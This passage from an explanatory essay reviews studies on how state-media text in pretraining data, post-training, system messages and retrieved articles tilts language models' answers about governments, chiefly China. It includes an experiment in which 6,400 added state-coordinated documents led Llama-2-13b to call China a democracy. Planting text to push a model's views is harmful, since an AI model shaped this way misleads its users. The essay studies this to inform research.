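*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a *Nature* paper by Waight, Yang and colleagues, consists of six studies. For one of them, the researchers searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for wording that matches news written or coordinated by the Chinese state. About 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

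*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower share in a different collection, FineWeb-2, where state media supply 0.2% of the Chinese pages. It counted only pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues counted matching text wherever it appeared. State wording also reaches readers through newspapers, apps and reposts (Princeton SPIA, *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs*, 2026), so counting only the outlets' own pages will miss much of it.

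The shares are far higher in some languages with little text online, such as Uyghur (17.8%) and Belarusian (7.8%). In English, state media of all kinds supplied only 0.19% of pages by 2025, but the proportion of those pages from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93%. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump mainly to independent public broadcasters blocking the programs that collect web pages.

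To test whether state media in the training text affects a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama-2-13b, an older model from Meta, on state-coordinated documents. They compared the retrained model's answers about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics with those of the original. With as few as 6,400 added documents, the retrained model gave the more pro-government answer in nearly 80% of comparisons in Chinese, where 50% would mean no difference. Adding other Chinese text had a weaker effect, so more training in Chinese doesn't fully explain the result. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with similar writing systems.

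In one example, the researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy. The original model answered that it was, and the retrained one answered that China was a democracy. The researchers describe this in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, where they also warn that recently added documents influence a model more than earlier ones. In ordinary pretraining, those 6,400 documents would be scattered among vastly more. The experiment therefore shows which way such text pushes a model, but not how much of a commercial model's leaning the text explains.

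The evidence for commercial models is indirect. Nine annotators compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, the less free a country's press was, the more favourably models described its government in the country's own language than in English. Messing, one of the researchers, repeated this with current models and 38 countries and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers.

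The correlation is very strong, but it doesn't isolate the effect of state media. As with the answers about Ukraine, the cause could also be what ordinary people write in each language, or the model's inference about where the user lives. The retraining experiment makes an effect of state media more plausible because it changed only the training text.

### How both results can hold

The two studies measured different things. Waight and colleagues asked models about governments and compared the answers across languages, or from the same model with and without extra text. Bladon and Bent's main result concerns invented incidents described in English. State media could make a model's answers in Chinese more favourable to the Chinese government without changing how it answers in English about an invented incident involving an aircraft.

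Bladon and Bent's own data also provide some evidence that pretraining matters. All seven base models moved towards China when tested in Chinese instead of English, by between 0.06 and 0.81. If each were equally likely to move either way, all seven would move in the same direction less than 2% of the time. With the possible exception of GLM, these models had not been through the developers' assistant training, so the shift probably came from their pretraining text. The Chinese translations imitated the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, which may have increased the shift, but a base model would respond to that style only if it had learned to associate it with certain views.

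Post-training did not clearly strengthen this language effect. Five of the seven post-trained models moved towards China when prompted in Chinese, but the average change was only 0.20 larger than for the base models (p = 0.66). Qwen moved away from China, from +2.91 to +1.92.

Language had the clearest effect on Mistral, whose score for France rose from −1.46 in English to +0.45 in French. Bladon and Bent suggest that French brings out a French developer's leaning, but the developer may have little influence on the result. They say that this is the only case in which a post-trained model favoured France, yet their table lists positive scores in French for five other models, including +0.57 for Google's Gemma. Mistral's score did change the most, but the model put only 9% of its probability on the two letters in English, compared with 60% in French, so the two scores are hard to compare.

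One explanation that fits both studies is that pretraining teaches a model many positions and post-training selects which one it uses by default. Suppose half of a base model's training text about the valley comes from Norvia's newspapers and half from Telmar's. When the model continues a Norvian article, it puts the odds that Norvia is in the right at 20 to 1, and when it continues a Telmarian article, it favors Telmar by the same odds. If nothing in the prompt suggests who is writing, the two preferences cancel out and the model looks neutral. Post-training on answers that resemble the Norvian articles would then produce a strong preference for Norvia without teaching the model anything new about the valley. Asking the question in Norvian could have some of the same effect.

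On this account, base models can look neutral on average even though their training text was full of opinions, and a small amount of late training can have a large effect. Waight and colleagues' 6,400 documents came at the end of training, as post-training does. But neither study tested the account directly. Researchers could do so by training one base model with state media and one without, then giving both the same post-training. If the resulting assistants were equally favourable to China, the state media would have made no lasting difference.

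Post-training has several stages, and Bladon and Bent can't tell which of them changed Qwen, because developers rarely publish enough about the example answers, ratings and safety training they use. The researchers recommend testing models whose developers release a copy after every stage. They also can't tell whether Alibaba intended the result, since training a model to be helpful or to avoid offence might change its answers about countries as a side effect.

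### Instructions at the time of use

Developers and customers can also add a system message, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's question. Bladon and Bent used one to instruct Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible regardless of the countries involved, and roughly half of the leaning remained. When the question was which country acted more justifiably, Qwen's score for China fell from +3.09 to +1.37, or from odds of about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1. When the question was which country acted less justifiably, the score went from −3.11 to −1.99.

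Some of the reduction may instead come from removing a mention of the model's Chinese developer. Qwen 2.5's standard template inserts a system message that introduces the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud, unless the user supplies a different one. If the main test used that default, the neutral instruction replaced it. Repeating the test with an empty system message would show whether the mention matters.

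Documents that a system looks up while answering can have a similar effect. In an experiment on territorial disputes, Li and colleagues gave models articles from a country's state media, and the answers shifted towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest for articles in English, which governments write for foreign readers. If Norvia's foreign ministry connected a model to web search, the model's advice could lean towards whichever government had published more about the valley in English.

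### The developer's country

If developers shape a model's leaning, the country they work in might predict it. The broadest test of this is *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026). The researchers asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, such as Edward Snowden, in up to six languages. In a new conversation, each model then read its own description and rated the writer's probable opinion of the person, from very negative to very positive. The models never had to state an opinion, so this method is closer to ordinary use than a forced-choice question is.

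The researchers labelled each figure with the causes he or she supported or opposed, and averaged the ratings for each label. Western models were relatively positive about figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Chinese models were more critical of people whom the Chinese government regards as dissidents. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did, and rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders less favourably.

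That last comparison changes the language as well as the developer. This problem also affects the regional averages, though less severely. The researchers tested each model only in the languages it supports, so differences between regions can partly reflect which languages their models cover. The ratings also depend on how each model judges tone, so a Chinese model and an American one might rate their descriptions of an activist differently even if the descriptions were identical. Having one fixed panel of models rate all the descriptions would remove this difference.

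Models from the same country also differed considerably. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were at opposite ends of the American group, with Gemini more favourable to progressive figures and Grok to those associated with national sovereignty. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen was comparatively favourable to the United States and Europe, and Baidu's model to China and Russia. In Bladon and Bent's stories, however, a smaller version of Qwen was the only model that clearly favoured China, most of all against Western countries and Japan, so the two tests give conflicting impressions of Qwen's leaning.

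Results for DeepSeek are similarly mixed. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high on 1,200 questions. In Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 gave about 1.5 times as many answers that the study classified as propaganda as o3-mini-high did. In English, DeepSeek-R1 gave one such answer and o3-mini-high gave two. Messing found that the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China of nine current models in both languages. But an earlier DeepSeek model's UN votes were closer to France's than to China's. PowerBench also found no clear difference between American and Chinese developers' models in whose citizens they protected.

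The developer's country seems to matter most for questions about China itself, such as its leaders, institutions or critics, because a Chinese developer has the strongest reasons to control what its model says about them. It matters less for UN resolutions about food or requests to take over an archive. Bladon and Bent left out Taiwan, Xinjiang, Hong Kong and Tiananmen because their test needed stories that could apply to any two countries, so they may have missed the topics on which Chinese models differ most from Western ones.

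Even if a model's leaning were reliably linked to its developer's country, that wouldn't identify the stage of training that produced it. A Chinese company may collect more Chinese text, hire Chinese raters and write instructions with Chinese law in mind, and Buyl and colleagues did not try to separate these causes. Comparing models that different developers have built from the same base would help, because they share the same pretraining. The Gemma models that Kamińska and Klynina tested come close to this. Among them, the Russian-oriented version rejected Russian disinformation most firmly, so the developer's country would have been a poor predictor of the leaning.
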